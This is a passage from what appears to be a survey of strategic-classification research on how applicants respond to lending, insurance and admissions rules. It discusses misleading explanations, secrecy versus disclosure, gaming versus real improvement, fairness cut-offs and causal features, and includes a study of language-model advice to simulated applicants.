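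Most of the mistakes fit the theory. When the weights were unequal, participants spent too few hours on the most important feature, on average 2.13 too few with two features and 4.11 too few with four. In the condition with four unequal features, 18 of the 24 participants spent time on the LinkedIn profile, where any time was wasted. They may have overestimated its weight, or they may just have disliked leaving a feature untouched. A few participants made the opposite mistake and put all 10 hours into the most important feature.

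When there were two features with similar weights, everyone who missed the best answer spent too long on the résumé, which started at 40 points, while the cover letter started at 60. They seem to have been trying to improve the weaker part of the application. A designer who corrected only for misread weights would miss this tendency.

The survey took about five and a half minutes and concerned an imaginary application. Someone with months to prepare and a real place at stake might do better or get help. But nearly everyone in the hardest condition answered wrongly, even though the chart was truthful and complete and the arithmetic was short. The survey's rules also had at most four features, and most real rules have more.

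### Explanations that mislead

Institutions often explain a decision without publishing the rule. One common explanation is a simple approximation of the rule that is accurate near the person's current features. *Strategic Learning with Local Explanations as Feedback* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2025) shows how such an explanation can lead people to act in ways that harm them.

In one example, a car insurer predicts a customer's accident costs as x², where x is a feature the customer can lower. The customer starts at 5, so the prediction is 25. The insurer explains it with the straight line that touches the curve at that point, 10x − 25. According to the line, each unit of reduction saves 10. Each of the first three units costs the customer 9, and further reductions cost much more, so the customer lowers x to 2.

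According to the line, the customer would save 30 at a cost of 27. The real prediction falls only from 25 to 4, a saving of 21, so the customer ends up 6 worse off than if they had done nothing. With the full formula, they would have lowered x by only half a unit, for a net gain of 0.25. The explanation was true at the customer's starting point but became misleading when the customer used it to plan a large change. At x = 2, the line gives accident costs of −5, which is impossible.

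Vo and colleagues prove that, to avoid this, an explanation must not exaggerate the gain from any change that would really improve the person's prediction. If it exaggerates even one such gain, some possible costs of effort would lead the person to harm themselves. An explanation is safe whatever the costs if it also doesn't exaggerate the gain from changes that wouldn't improve the prediction. In a simulation with 100 people, a curved approximation broke the condition and left 49% of them worse off. That figure depends on the formula Vo and colleagues chose for the predictions, so it isn't an estimate of how often real explanations do harm.

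Another common kind of explanation gives each feature an importance score, which describes how the feature's contribution to a prediction compares with its usual contribution. People can easily mistake these scores for advice. In a second example, raising a feature from 4 always lowers the predicted risk, so the right advice doesn't depend on other people's data. But the sign of the score does. A widely used method gives the feature a score of −3 if other people's values are spread evenly from 2 to 5, and +12 if they are spread evenly from 2 to 8.

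Vo and colleagues recommend that the institution instead tell people what to do, by naming a specific set of new features and the prediction that would follow. People who know what the change would require of them can decide whether it is worth making, so a truthful recommendation can't leave them worse off than if they changed nothing. It would also have spared the survey participants from having to use the weights to plan their changes.

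But "no worse than staying put" is a weak guarantee. Suppose the lender truthfully tells an applicant at 65 that a score of 84 will get them a loan. The applicant complies, because the change takes 19 units of effort and the loan is worth 20. A score of 80 would also have got them the loan, for only 15 units of effort. A borrower would want the easiest change that works, but the institution chooses the recommendation, and in the training procedure of Vo and colleagues it does so to make its own predictions more accurate.

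### Telling the truth but not all of it

An institution can also be truthful but vague about its rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies people who share beliefs about how likely each possible rule is and respond accordingly. The institution can then release just enough true information to steer them towards responses that make its decisions more accurate.

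Suppose the lender in the single-score example uses a cut-off of 60 but says only that it is either 60 or 80, and applicants think the two equally likely. They then believe that a score of 60 gives them a 50% chance of a loan, which is worth 10 units of effort. Unqualified people who start above 50 raise their scores to 60, and the rest give up. The lender therefore makes 10 bad loans per 100 applicants, instead of the 20 it would make if it published the cut-off, and it still accepts everyone who is qualified.

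The vague statement helps the lender but leads some qualified people to make unnecessary effort. Those who start between 70 and 80 think it worthwhile to raise their scores to 80 to be sure of getting the loan, although they already qualify. A published cut-off of 70 would have served the lender equally well, with 10 bad loans and the same total effort from qualified people. The vague statement also stops working once applicants hear that someone got a loan with a score of 62.

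### Guessing a hidden rule

If an institution doesn't disclose its rule, people look at its past decisions. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) ask whether hiding the current rule helps an institution that is still learning which rule to use. In their setting, applicants arrive one at a time, and the institution can change its rule after each one.

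Applicants respond to the current rule if it is public. If it is hidden, they respond to a weighted average of past rules, as students might use the cut-offs that universities published in earlier years. Each rule counts γ times as much as the one that followed it, where γ lies between 0 and 1, so older rules count for more when γ is high.

Hiding the rule can lead the institution to make many more mistakes. Shao and colleagues prove that in the worst case it multiplies the number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. In other cases the multiplier is the largest number of starting points from which people can reach the same features. They also give a learning procedure that keeps the increase to roughly the product of these two multipliers.

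Part of the reason is that hiding the rule makes the institution's data less reliable. People who can see that acceptance is out of reach have no reason to change their features, so the institution observes their true ones. If they rely on an outdated rule instead, they may change their features anyway, and the institution then can't tell what the original ones were.

These are worst-case results for institutions that follow a fixed learning procedure, and they assume that some rule would classify everyone correctly after people respond. An institution that used this rule from the start and never changed it would make no mistakes, whether or not the rule was public. The results are therefore a reason for institutions that keep revising their rules to avoid secrecy. They also concern a mild form of secrecy, since applicants eventually see every past rule in full.

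People who can't see previous rules can copy others who succeeded, but only those they know. In the model in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025), the more people rely on imitation, the less their responses reduce the institution's accuracy.

*Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2022) studies this problem when people can't see the rule and learn about it from others. Different groups can then learn different things about the same rule, such as the lender's weights of 0.8 on repayment history and 0.2 on savings. People in one group know borrowers with all kinds of repayment histories, and can see that good histories lead to loans. In another group, hardly anyone has borrowed before, so their histories all look alike, and the only visible difference between those who got loans and those who didn't is their savings.

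Everyone then puts in 10 units of effort. People in the first group work on their repayment history and add 8 points to their total, while people in the second work on their savings and add 2. If these changes also make people better able to repay, in proportion to the weights, the first group improves four times as much. Both groups face the same rule, need the same effort to make a given change, and work equally hard, but a lender who looked only at the totals could easily conclude that the second group hadn't tried.

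### Advice from language models

People who don't know a rule can now ask a chatbot for advice. In *How Strategic Agents Respond*, Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025) tested what would happen if people followed that advice. They simulated 1,000 applicants in each of five settings, using real datasets on hiring, income, law school, loans and public assistance. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 a description of the task and each person's features, but not the rule. The models returned only numbers for how much effort to put into each feature and in which direction, and the simulated applicants did exactly as advised.

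Xie and colleagues compared the results with a version of the standard response model, in which applicants know how the rule's score changes near their current features. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the rule accepts anyone at 0.5 or above. The average gains were:

| Setting | Standard model | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.160 | 0.312 |
| Income | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
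| Law school | 0.081 | 0.072 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| Public assistance | 0.215 | 0.219 | 0.220 | 0.179 |
| Loans | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the standard model reasonably approximates average behaviour under such advice. That is roughly right for four of the settings, but not for loans. In the loan setting, the standard response put most of the effort into having more real-estate loans, because that raised the score under this particular rule. GPT-5's advice was to reduce debts and use less of the available credit, with almost no change in real-estate loans. That advice is sensible for someone who can't see the rule, but it barely changed the score.

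Whether GPT-5's advice made people better borrowers depends on the model of repayment. When Xie and colleagues used the lender's own simple formula as the true model, the advice lowered average qualification by 0.002, while the standard response raised it by 0.001. When they used a neural network instead, the advice raised average qualification by 0.092 and the standard response raised it by 0.025. If the neural network is closer to reality, a lender who expected the standard response would be guarding against gaming by people who were in fact becoming better borrowers.

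Under the rules in this study, the standard model has everyone make the same changes, whatever their starting point. The language models gave different people different advice and usually spread the effort more evenly across features. In hiring, the standard response put nearly all the effort into computer skills, while GPT-4o on average divided most of it about equally between those skills and education. The standard model might be adequate for a designer who needs only the average gain in score, but not for one who needs to know which features people will change.

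A larger gain in score doesn't mean better advice. The language models sometimes recommended more effort than the result was worth, which is how GPT-5's advice could raise the score more than a best response would.

Xie and colleagues did not observe human behaviour, and they leave the comparison with real responses to future work. Real people might ignore the advice, follow only part of it or ask a different question. The three models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones. But if many applicants consult the same model, their mistakes will tend to be in the same direction. A response model that assumes independent errors centred on zero would then fit their behaviour poorly.

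### Fairness rules that people see only in part

Some institutions use different cut-offs for different groups to make acceptance rates more equal, and must then decide whether to publish them. If the cut-offs are public, people in the advantaged group may have more means to adjust to them. The gap in acceptance rates can then be larger than if the institution had not tried to be fair, which is called fairness reversal. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that hiding the cut-offs causes a different problem, because qualified people aim for the wrong target.

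In this model, "hidden" means that everyone aims for the same cut-off, which lies between the two real ones. Suppose the lender requires 80 from the advantaged group and 70 from the disadvantaged group, and everyone believes the cut-off is 75. Advantaged applicants who start below 80 raise their scores too little or not at all, so the lender refuses half of the qualified people in that group. Disadvantaged applicants who aim for 75 get their loans, but those who start below 75 work harder than they need to.

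Lv and colleagues state as a theorem that hiding the cut-offs always reduces the expected number of qualified people accepted. The example supports this for the advantaged group. Their proof also includes wrongful refusals in the disadvantaged group, which seems to conflict with their assumption that people in this group aim above the cut-off that applies to them.

As a compromise, Lv and colleagues propose that the institution publish a list of fairness rules it might be using without saying which one it has chosen. Applicants start with some belief about each rule and update it after every decision they receive. Lv and colleagues prove that these beliefs converge on the true rule, provided that the rules on the list lead to decisions that can be told apart. They also argue that the gap between groups is smaller under the compromise than under full disclosure, and that the institution accepts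 more qualified people than it would under secrecy. Simulations on three real datasets and one artificial one gave consistent results.

The smaller gap seems unlikely to last, because once applicants have worked out which rule applies, they know as much as they would under full disclosure. In one set of simulations, the difference in acceptance rates between groups rose from 0.170 after 5 rounds to 0.188 after 40, while the measure of qualified people accepted rose from 0.545 to 0.573. We would expect both changes if the compromise slowly turned into disclosure. The mechanism also works only if people apply repeatedly and learn from each answer, and few people apply for a mortgage 40 times.

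### Secrecy or disclosure

The usual argument for keeping a rule secret is that people can't game it if they don't know it. This argument is strongest when gaming is the only way to change the features, as with many signs of spam, and when the institution rarely changes its rule. It is much weaker for lending or admissions, where secrecy also keeps people from learning which improvements would count.

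Secrecy also holds back people with no informed friends or advisers more than it does others. Cheap advice from language models may narrow this gap. In four of the five settings that Xie and colleagues studied, such advice, given without access to the rule, brought applicants more than half the score gain they would get under the standard model. For the same reason, an institution shouldn't count on secrecy to stop gaming.

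Vo and colleagues give some better reasons not to publish everything. An insurer that has paid for a good model doesn't want competitors to copy it. A duty to publish the whole model might push institutions towards simpler and less accurate ones, and customers would learn nothing from a list of a billion parameters. But an institution can keep its model private and still tell people what would change its decision, as the law sometimes requires.

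For a lender, this could mean telling each refused applicant the easiest change that would get them a loan, and promising to lend if they make it. Applicants who compared their targets could still work out part of the rule, and some would reach their target by gaming. The field experiment in Kenya also measured how much accuracy an institution loses by being transparent. The institution has to weigh that loss against the effort people waste when they guess the rule.

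The lender can test beforehand how people will read whatever it decides to tell them. The bar-chart survey needed only 100 participants and a few minutes from each. A lender could show a draft explanation to a sample of applicants, ask what they would do next, and compare their answers with what the rule would reward.

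## Assuming that people can foresee what their effort will bring

An applicant who knows the lender's rule perfectly still has to guess what their effort will achieve. The standard response model omits this guess, because in it people know exactly what their features will be after a change, and the cost depends only on the change.

Suppose instead that effort in the lender's example brings 4 points more or 4 points fewer than expected, with equal chances, and that applicants find out which only afterwards. Someone who starts at 62 needs 18 points to reach a cut-off of 80. To be certain of reaching it, they would have to put in 22 units of effort for a loan worth 20. Putting in 14 would give them an even chance of the loan, but that chance is worth only 10. So they give up, as does everyone else who needs more than 16 points. A lender who assumes perfect foresight and sets the cut-off at 80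 therefore refuses the 4 applicants per 100 who start between 60 and 64, a tenth of all qualified applicants. A cut-off of 76 would have sorted everyone correctly.

### Choosing before there is a score

These applicants at least know their starting score and what a point costs. A student deciding whether to study for an exam or pay someone else to sit it knows neither, because no score exists yet. If an imposter sits the exam, the student never gets a score of their own, so nobody can tell how many points the fraud added, and the imposter can hardly charge by the point.

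Zhang, Khalili and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Interventions as (Dis)Incentives for Strategic Manipulation*, use this example to argue for a different model, in which gaming has a fixed cost and an uncertain result. They also give the examples of an athlete who takes a banned drug without knowing how much it will help, and someone who buys a stolen card number without knowing its spending limit.

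Credit scores have had a similar market. The FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, brought a case against BoostMyScore, a company that allegedly charged between $325 and $4,000 to list customers on strangers' well-kept credit accounts. The company advertised gains of 100 to 120 points within two to six weeks, a promise the agency said it could not support. It agreed to settle. Its customers had paid in advance without knowing how the listing would affect their scores.

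### Studying or cheating

In the model of Zhang and colleagues, people can only game the rule or do nothing. Xie, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes*, add improvement. Unqualified people imitate qualified ones in one of two ways:

- **Improvement.** A student who studies succeeds with probability q. They are then qualified, and their score comes from the same distribution as other qualified people's scores. If they fail, they remain unqualified, though their score tends to be somewhat higher than it would have been.
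- **Gaming**, which Xie and colleagues call manipulation. A student who hires an imposter also gets a score from the qualified distribution, but remains unqualified. The college detects the fraud with probability ε and then rejects the student.

Qualified people do nothing, because in the model they cannot improve on the distribution they already have. People know how likely each score is after each choice, but not which score they will get.

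Let θ be the cut-off. F₁ is the probability that a qualified person scores below it, and F_I is the same probability for someone who studied and failed. C_M and C_I are the costs of gaming and of trying to improve, as fractions of the value of admission. Each student knows their own costs, but the college knows only how costs vary across the population.

A cheat gets in if the college misses the fraud and the imposter reaches the cut-off, which has probability (1 − ε)(1 − F₁). A student who studies gets in with probability q(1 − F₁) + (1 − q)(1 − F_I). Students cheat if their chance of admission minus the cost is at least as high for cheating as for studying. Collecting the terms gives

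(1 − q)(F_I − F₁) − ε(1 − F₁) ≥ C_M − C_I.

The first term is the advantage of cheating when studying would have failed. The second is the chance of admission lost to detection. The right side is the extra cost of cheating compared with studying, which is negative for people who find cheating less costly.

Suppose that 30% of qualified people score below the cut-off (F₁ = 0.3), as do 60% of those who studied and failed (F_I = 0.6), and that studying succeeds 30% of the time (q = 0.3). If the college catches half of all cheats, cheating gives a 35% chance of admission and studying gives 49%. The left side is 0.21 − 0.35 = −0.14, so people will cheat only if cheating costs them at least 0.14 less than studying. If the cost difference follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, about 39% of unqualified students will cheat.

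If detection falls to 20%, a cheat's chance of admission rises to 56%, the left side becomes 0.07, and about 56% of unqualified students cheat. The size of this change depends on how much costs vary. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the share would rise from 29% to 61%. Better teaching reduces cheating. With the standard deviation back at 0.5 and detection still at 20%, doubling q to 0.6 would lower the share of cheats from 56% to 48%.

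Under the standard response model, the lender could sort everyone correctly by raising the cut-off from 60 to 80, but no cut-off can do that here, because cheats whom the college fails to detect have the same spread of scores as qualified people. Scores also don't bunch at the cut-off, because nobody can aim for an exact score. This lack of bunching fits the smooth distribution of American credit scores better than the standard model does, although many other explanations would fit it too.

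### How the cut-off affects cheating

The cut-off can still change how many people cheat. Xie and colleagues prove that the direction depends on whether q + ε reaches 1.

If a cheat's chance of escaping detection, 1 − ε, is no better than a student's chance of studying successfully, studying always offers better odds of admission. Students who succeed score as well as cheats who escape detection, and students who fail still have some chance of getting in. The advantage of studying is largest when the college admits nearly everyone, because a cheat then risks detection with little to gain. As the cut-off increases, this advantage shrinks towards zero and the share of cheats rises steadily.

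If q + ε is below 1, a cheat is more likely than a student to get a qualified person's score. This advantage matters most at cut-offs that qualified people often reach but people who studied and failed seldom do. As the cut-off rises, cheating therefore increases to a peak and then falls, because even a cheat with a qualified person's score becomes unlikely to get in. The peak is at the cut-off score that is (1 − q)/(1 − q − ε) times as common among qualified people as among those who studied and failed. If either q or ε increases, the peak moves to a higher cut-off.

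With the numbers from the example and a standard deviation of 0.5, the shares of unqualified students who cheat are:

| | College admits nearly everyone | Cut-off in the example | College admits hardly anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.3, ε = 0.2 | 34% | 56% | 50% |
| q = 0.5, ε = 0.5 | 16% | 34% | 50% |

In the last column, the college admits hardly anyone, so both kinds of effort are pointless. Yet half of the unqualified students cheat and the other half study, because the model makes everyone do one or the other. Xie and colleagues argue that people who want to do neither have already left the system, and that doing nothing is equivalent to an attempt to improve that takes no effort and fails. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, where people may do nothing, gaming disappears at very high cut-offs as well as at very low ones. The steady rise in cheating up to the very highest cut-offs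 therefore depends on excluding the option to do nothing.

### What the institution gains and loses

An institution that ignores how people respond picks the cut-off that would be best if nobody studied or cheated. Xie and colleagues compare the utility it expects with the utility it would actually get, assuming that it gains 1 for each qualified person it accepts and loses 1 for each unqualified one. They divide the gap into three parts.

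When a student successfully improves, the college gains in two ways, because it no longer risks admitting an unqualified student and may admit a qualified one. When a student tries to improve and fails, the college loses, because the student is still unqualified but has a somewhat better score and is more likely to get in. The college usually loses from gaming too, but it can gain if it detects cheating well enough, because some of the students it catches would have got in by luck if they hadn't cheated.

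To put numbers on this, suppose that 10% of unqualified students would reach the cut-off without doing anything. The other figures are those of the first example, with q = 0.3. Per 100 unqualified students:

| | 20% detection | 50% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from successful improvement | 11 | 15 |
| Loss from failed improvement | 9 | 13 |
| Loss from gaming | 26 | 10 |
| Net change | −24 | −8 |

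Better detection reduces the total loss by two thirds, but the loss from failed improvement goes up because more students try to improve. A designer who tracked only the number of unqualified students with improved scores might mistake these failed attempts for a new form of gaming.

Anticipating responses led the lender in the earlier example to raise its cut-off, but here it can lead an institution to lower it. Xie and colleagues prove that if studying is likely enough to succeed, and some cut-off would lead at least half of unqualified people to study, an institution that anticipates responses sets a lower cut-off than one that ignores them. A lower cut-off makes studying more worthwhile, and the institution benefits when unqualified people become qualified.

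### Changing the weights

Xie and colleagues then let the institution change the weights on the three parts when it chooses a cut-off. Its actual utility still depends on the true weights, so any change lowers that utility, but it may also reduce gaming. Extra weight on successful improvement lowers the cut-off, while extra weight on failed improvement raises it if most people are unqualified.

Lowering the cut-off reduces gaming if q + ε is at least 1 or the cut-off is below the peak. Raising it reduces gaming if the cut-off is above the peak, most people are unqualified, and the people who would game the rule of an institution that ignored how people respond outnumber those for whom gaming takes less effort than improvement.

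The same change can also make outcomes fairer between two groups when each has its own cut-off. The measure in the main results is equal opportunity, which compares the shares of qualified people accepted in each group. Xie and colleagues prove that suitable weights can reduce both gaming and this gap in three situations: when both groups need a lower cut-off to reduce gaming, when both need a higher one, and when the disadvantaged group needs a lower one while the advantaged group needs a higher one. (The printed theorem has the groups the other way round in the mixed case, but the proof supports this version.)

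That guarantee does not hold when the disadvantaged group needs a higher cut-off and the advantaged group a lower one. Raising the disadvantaged group's cut-off would discourage gaming in that group, but it would also exclude more of its qualified members and widen the gap.

Even where the guarantee holds, little follows from it about moderate changes, because the proofs make one weight so large that it outweighs everything else and pushes the cut-off to the bottom or the top of the scale. At the top, the institution treats both groups equally because it accepts nobody. One simulation on artificial data seems to have ended up there. The reweighted rule cut the gap in equal opportunity from 0.084 to 0.002, but the institution's utility was zero for both groups and exactly half of the unqualified people gamed the rule, which is what the model predicts when an institution accepts almost nobody.

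### Results with American credit scores

The simulations with FICO scores show more clearly what moderate weights can do. Xie and colleagues compared three rules for Caucasian and African American borrowers. The first ignores borrowers' responses, the second anticipates them, and the third also gives successful improvement 1.5 times the usual weight. This extra weight should reduce gaming because both groups' cut-offs were below the peak.

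| | Ignores responses | Anticipates them | Anticipates them, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in equal opportunity | 0.136 | 0.055 | 0.028 |
| Unqualified people who game, Caucasian | 0.331 | 0.211 | 0.140 |
| Unqualified people who game, African American | 0.513 | 0.278 | 0.155 |
| Lender's utility, Caucasian | 0.698 | 0.704 | 0.701 |
| Lender's utility, African American | 0.171 | 0.203 | 0.189 |

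Anticipating responses accounted for three quarters of the reduction in the gap and also made the lender better off. Reweighting then halved the remaining gap. It reduced the lender's utility from Caucasian borrowers by less than 1%, and its utility from African American borrowers by about 7%. Xie and colleagues call these decreases slight, and the reweighted rule still gives the lender more utility from both groups than the rule that ignores responses. In simulations with Asian and Hispanic borrowers, the gap similarly fell from 0.089 to 0.047 and then to 0.022.

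Only the score distributions, the repayment rates and the shares of qualified people came from real data. Xie and colleagues assumed that improvement succeeds 30% of the time and that lenders detect half of all gaming. They used the same bell curve of cost differences for every group, and modelled the scores of people who fail to improve by averaging the parameters of the curves for qualified and unqualified people. Their most important assumption was that borrowers respond by imitation. The table therefore shows what these rules would do to real score distributions if people behaved as they do in the model. Lenders also couldn't simply adopt these rules, because American law forbids setting credit terms by race.

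Xie and colleagues also tested what happens if the lender is wrong about q or ε. They added random errors, with a standard deviation of up to 0.1, to the lender's estimate of one of them at a time, and averaged the results over ten rounds. With errors in q, extra weight on improvement still reduced the gap from 0.057 to 0.043, and gaming among unqualified African American borrowers from 28% to 22%. With errors in ε, it reduced the gap from 0.050 to 0.037. These effects are smaller than before, but the extra weight was also smaller (1.25 instead of 1.5), so they don't show that the errors did much damage.

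An error of 0.1 is large when the true q is 0.3, so this is reasonable evidence that the method doesn't need precise estimates. But the errors were centred on zero, so the test doesn't show what happens when a lender consistently overrates borrowers' chances of improving. It also didn't vary the costs or the scores of failed improvers, and didn't cover borrowers who misjudge their own chances. Xie and colleagues outline experiments for estimating the inputs, but acknowledge that the experiments would be expensive and that applying the model could have unexpected social effects.

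### When people know where they start

In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement*, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh (2025) keep the uncertainty about results but assume that people know their starting score. Gaming and improvement each take a fixed amount of effort and add a random number of points. Improvement takes more effort and tends to add more points, and it always makes the person qualified. People who are already qualified can also do either.

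Suppose that gaming adds between 0 and 20 points, all equally likely, and takes effort equal to 20% of the value of acceptance. Improvement adds between 20 and 40 points, also all equally likely, and takes effort equal to 30% of that value. Someone 1 point below the cut-off has a 95% chance of acceptance by gaming, which makes it the better choice. Someone 10 points below has a 50% chance by gaming but is certain to get in by improving. With these numbers, people less than 2 points below the cut-off game, those between 2 and 34 points below it improve, and those further below do nothing.

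This gives the institution a reason to raise its cut-off. Most people just below a high cut-off are already qualified, so their gaming does not harm the institution, while unqualified people are so far below it that they can get in only by improving. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh prove that, under several conditions on scores and costs, an institution that anticipates responses sets a higher cut-off than one that ignores them. Unqualified people then game less and improve more, but qualified people game more, which is a known burden of a higher cut-off.

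Xie and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about the cut-off because their assumptions differed. A high cut-off makes honest effort look hopeless if people don't know their score and may fail to improve, but it makes gaming look hopeless if they know their score and can count on becoming qualified. Even in Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's simulations, the anticipating institution set the lower cut-off when most of a group was unqualified. A designer who knows only that people face uncertainty therefore can't tell whether to raise or lower the cut-off.

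The simulations may also overstate the effect of effort. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh cite evidence that improvement typically adds 45 to 85 points to a credit score, but they seem to have entered this as 45% to 85% of the whole scale. Credit scores span 550 points, so the correct range would be about 8% to 15%.

### Whom people copy

Xie and colleagues build their model on imitation for two reasons. Psychologists have long found that people learn new behaviour by copying others. Institutions also tend to drop features that are easy to fake, so copying a qualified person's whole profile becomes the better way to cheat. Other researchers use "imitation" to mean quite different behaviour, and get different results.

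*Can Algorithms be Explained Without Compromising Efficiency?* (Barsotti, Koçer and Santos, 2022) simulated 100 bank customers. Some of them partly replaced their own best response with the average change that a random sample of others had made. The more they relied on copying, the fewer extra unqualified people got loans, because a change that suits the average person is often too small or unnecessary for the person copying it.

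*Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) finds that imitation can make an institution's classifier less accurate. People look for someone similar whom the institution has accepted and change their own features until they closely resemble that person. This is a good way to get accepted if the institution tries to treat similar people alike. Classifiers built for people who respond independently typically lost 2% to 4% of their accuracy when simulated people copied accepted peers, and 1% to 2% when only half of them did.

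Copying a random person's change may achieve nothing, whereas copying an accepted person means adopting features that the classifier has already accepted. In the simulations by Lv and colleagues, people also can't give up once they can see an accepted peer, so some may put in more effort than acceptance is worth. Being unable to give up could help explain why copying got more rejected people accepted than responding independently did. Someone who sees no accepted peer changes nothing, so under this model a person's chances depend partly on whom they know about.

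### Do people know their chances?

Xie and colleagues drop the assumption that people know their exact score, but people in their model still know q, ε and every score distribution. Research on students suggests that they often don't know this much.

*Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fryer, 2011) reports experiments with about 27,000 pupils in 203 schools in Dallas, New York and Chicago. Schools paid pupils for reading books, for results on interim tests or for grades. If pupils could foresee what effort would bring, the payments should have led them to work harder and score better. The effect on state test scores was statistically zero in every city. In New York, where pupils earned money for their interim test results, scores on those tests didn't rise either.

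In the working paper of the same title, Fryer (2010) suggests that pupils had little idea how to turn their excitement about the rewards into achievement. But the data fit other explanations equally well, such as poor self-control or unpredictable results. The experiments could also have missed small effects, and pupils reported hardly any extra effort, so this isn't clearly a case of people trying hard and failing. Fryer also cites a scholarship programme in Kenya that rewarded girls for test results and raised their scores. The evidence therefore gives reason to doubt that people can always foresee the results of effort, but it doesn't prove that they never can.

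Students misjudge their results even when the exam is about to begin. *Grade prediction in the middle east* (2024) found that good students predicted their grades fairly realistically, while weak students overestimated theirs. *Low-Performing Students Confidently Overpredict Their Grade Performance throughout the Semester* (2023) found the same tendency among American undergraduates, and it persisted from exam to exam. The two studies differ on confidence, since the weak students in the first were less sure of their predictions than the good students. In both, the errors are largest among people who are not yet qualified, whose choices drive the model of Xie and colleagues.

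Overconfidence of this kind could reduce cheating by making honest work look more promising than it is. In the example with 20% detection, if students believe studying succeeds 60% of the time when the true figure is 30%, the share who cheat falls from 56% to 48%. But the number who study and fail rises from 31 to 36 out of every 100 unqualified students. A college that looked only at cheating would count the mistaken belief as a benefit, and the belief might not last. *Multitasking, Learning, and Incentives* (Fryer and Holden, 2013) argues that rewards can even reduce effort if trying harder teaches people that they are less able than they thought, and the paper's experiment in fifty Houston schools was consistent with this.

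## Assuming that a response is gaming, or that it is improvement

The lender's cut-off of 80 depends on the assumption that raising a score never makes anyone more likely to repay. Suppose instead that people raise their scores through real study, such as learning to manage their money, and that anyone who reaches 60 this way will repay. Each point still takes one unit of effort, and a loan is still worth 20.

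With a cut-off of 60, everyone who starts between 40 and 60 now climbs to 60 and becomes qualified. The lender makes 60 loans per 100 applicants, and all of them are repaid. With a cut-off of 80, those 20 people would have to climb more than 20 points, so they do nothing and remain unqualified. Only people who start between 60 and 80 climb, and they would have repaid anyway.

| Cut-off | What climbing changes | Loans repaid | Loans not repaid | People qualified afterwards |
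|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Only the score | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| 60 | The score and the ability to repay | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 80 | Only the score | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 80 | The score and the ability to repay | 40 | 0 | 40 |

A lender who expects study and gets gaming makes the 20 bad loans in the first row, and soon discovers the mistake because borrowers default. A lender who expects gaming when people would have studied gets no such warning. With a cut-off of 80, the lender's records are the same whether people climb by gaming or by studying. Every borrower repays, and the people the lender refused could not have repaid. The lender's decisions are 100% accurate, but 20 people per 100 have lost a reason to become qualified.

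Real applicants would probably do some of each. Suppose a share s of the unqualified people who climb do so by studying, and the rest by gaming. Compared with a cut-off of 80, a cut-off of 60 brings 20s more good loans and 20(1 − s) more bad ones. A designer who cares only about accuracy will choose 80 unless they all study, because refusing them all never counts as a mistake. A lender who earns as much on a good loan as it loses on a bad one should choose 60 if more than half of them study. If a bad loan costs four times what a good one earns, s has to exceed 80%.

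### Causal and non-causal features

To estimate s, the lender has to know how a change in the score affects the person. Researchers call a feature causal if changing it changes the qualification, and non-causal if it only correlates with the qualification. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) uses income and education as an example. A higher income may help someone repay a loan, while education may predict repayment only because both depend on family background. A rule that rewards education would then attract people who have new certificates but are no more able to repay than before.

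It might seem that a designer should simply drop the non-causal features. But Miller and colleagues show that a rule based only on a non-causal feature can still lead people to improve. Suppose a firm judges applicants by a portfolio, which reflects skill but doesn't create it. Training does create skill, though the firm can't see it. An applicant who adds a units of training and b units to the portfolio pays a cost of

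½(1.25a² − ab + b²).

The term −ab makes portfolio work easier for people who are also training. If each unit of portfolio is worth 1 to the applicant, the best response is to add 1.25 units to the portfolio and 0.5 units of training, which raises skill by 0.5. Without that term, the applicant would work only on the portfolio. Whether a rule leads to improvement therefore depends on how difficult the actions are, separately and together, as well as on what they cause.

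Miller and colleagues also prove that a method for designing rules that lead to improvement must solve a causal problem. Imagine a procedure that takes in records and costs, and either returns a rule that makes people improve or reports that none exists. A researcher could use it to find out what causes what:

1. Take two facts that are known to be directly linked, such as skill and open-source work, without knowing which causes the other.
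2. Treat skill as the qualification. Tell the procedure that changing the amount of open-source work is free, and that changing anything else costs more than it could be worth.
3. If the work causes skill, some change in the work raises skill, and a rule can reward exactly that change. The procedure returns a rule.
4. If skill causes the work, no change in the work affects skill, so the procedure reports failure.

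Running this procedure once for each link gives the direction of every link. These directions generally can't be worked out from records alone, so the procedure must rely on causal knowledge from another source. The proof assumes that wherever one fact causes another, some change in the first raises the average of the second. This is true of many common models but not all.

The theorem rules out any method that works reliably from past records alone. A guess could still be right, and experiments can reveal causes. But guessing is risky. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding punctuality doesn't raise productivity, though it sounds as if it would.

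Their second result concerns the costs that Milli and colleagues used to prove the trade-off between accuracy and burden. In the causal version of those costs, a change has zero cost exactly when it doesn't make the person more qualified. A designer who can write down such costs has already worked out which features are causal.

### Which effort a rule can bring about

Even a teacher who knows that studying causes learning may not be able to get students to study. Kleinberg and Raghavan ask which kinds of effort a rule can bring about when the evaluator sees only the resulting features. In their classroom example, a student divides a fixed number of hours between studying, cheating on a test and copying homework. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score, and an hour of studying adds 2 to both.

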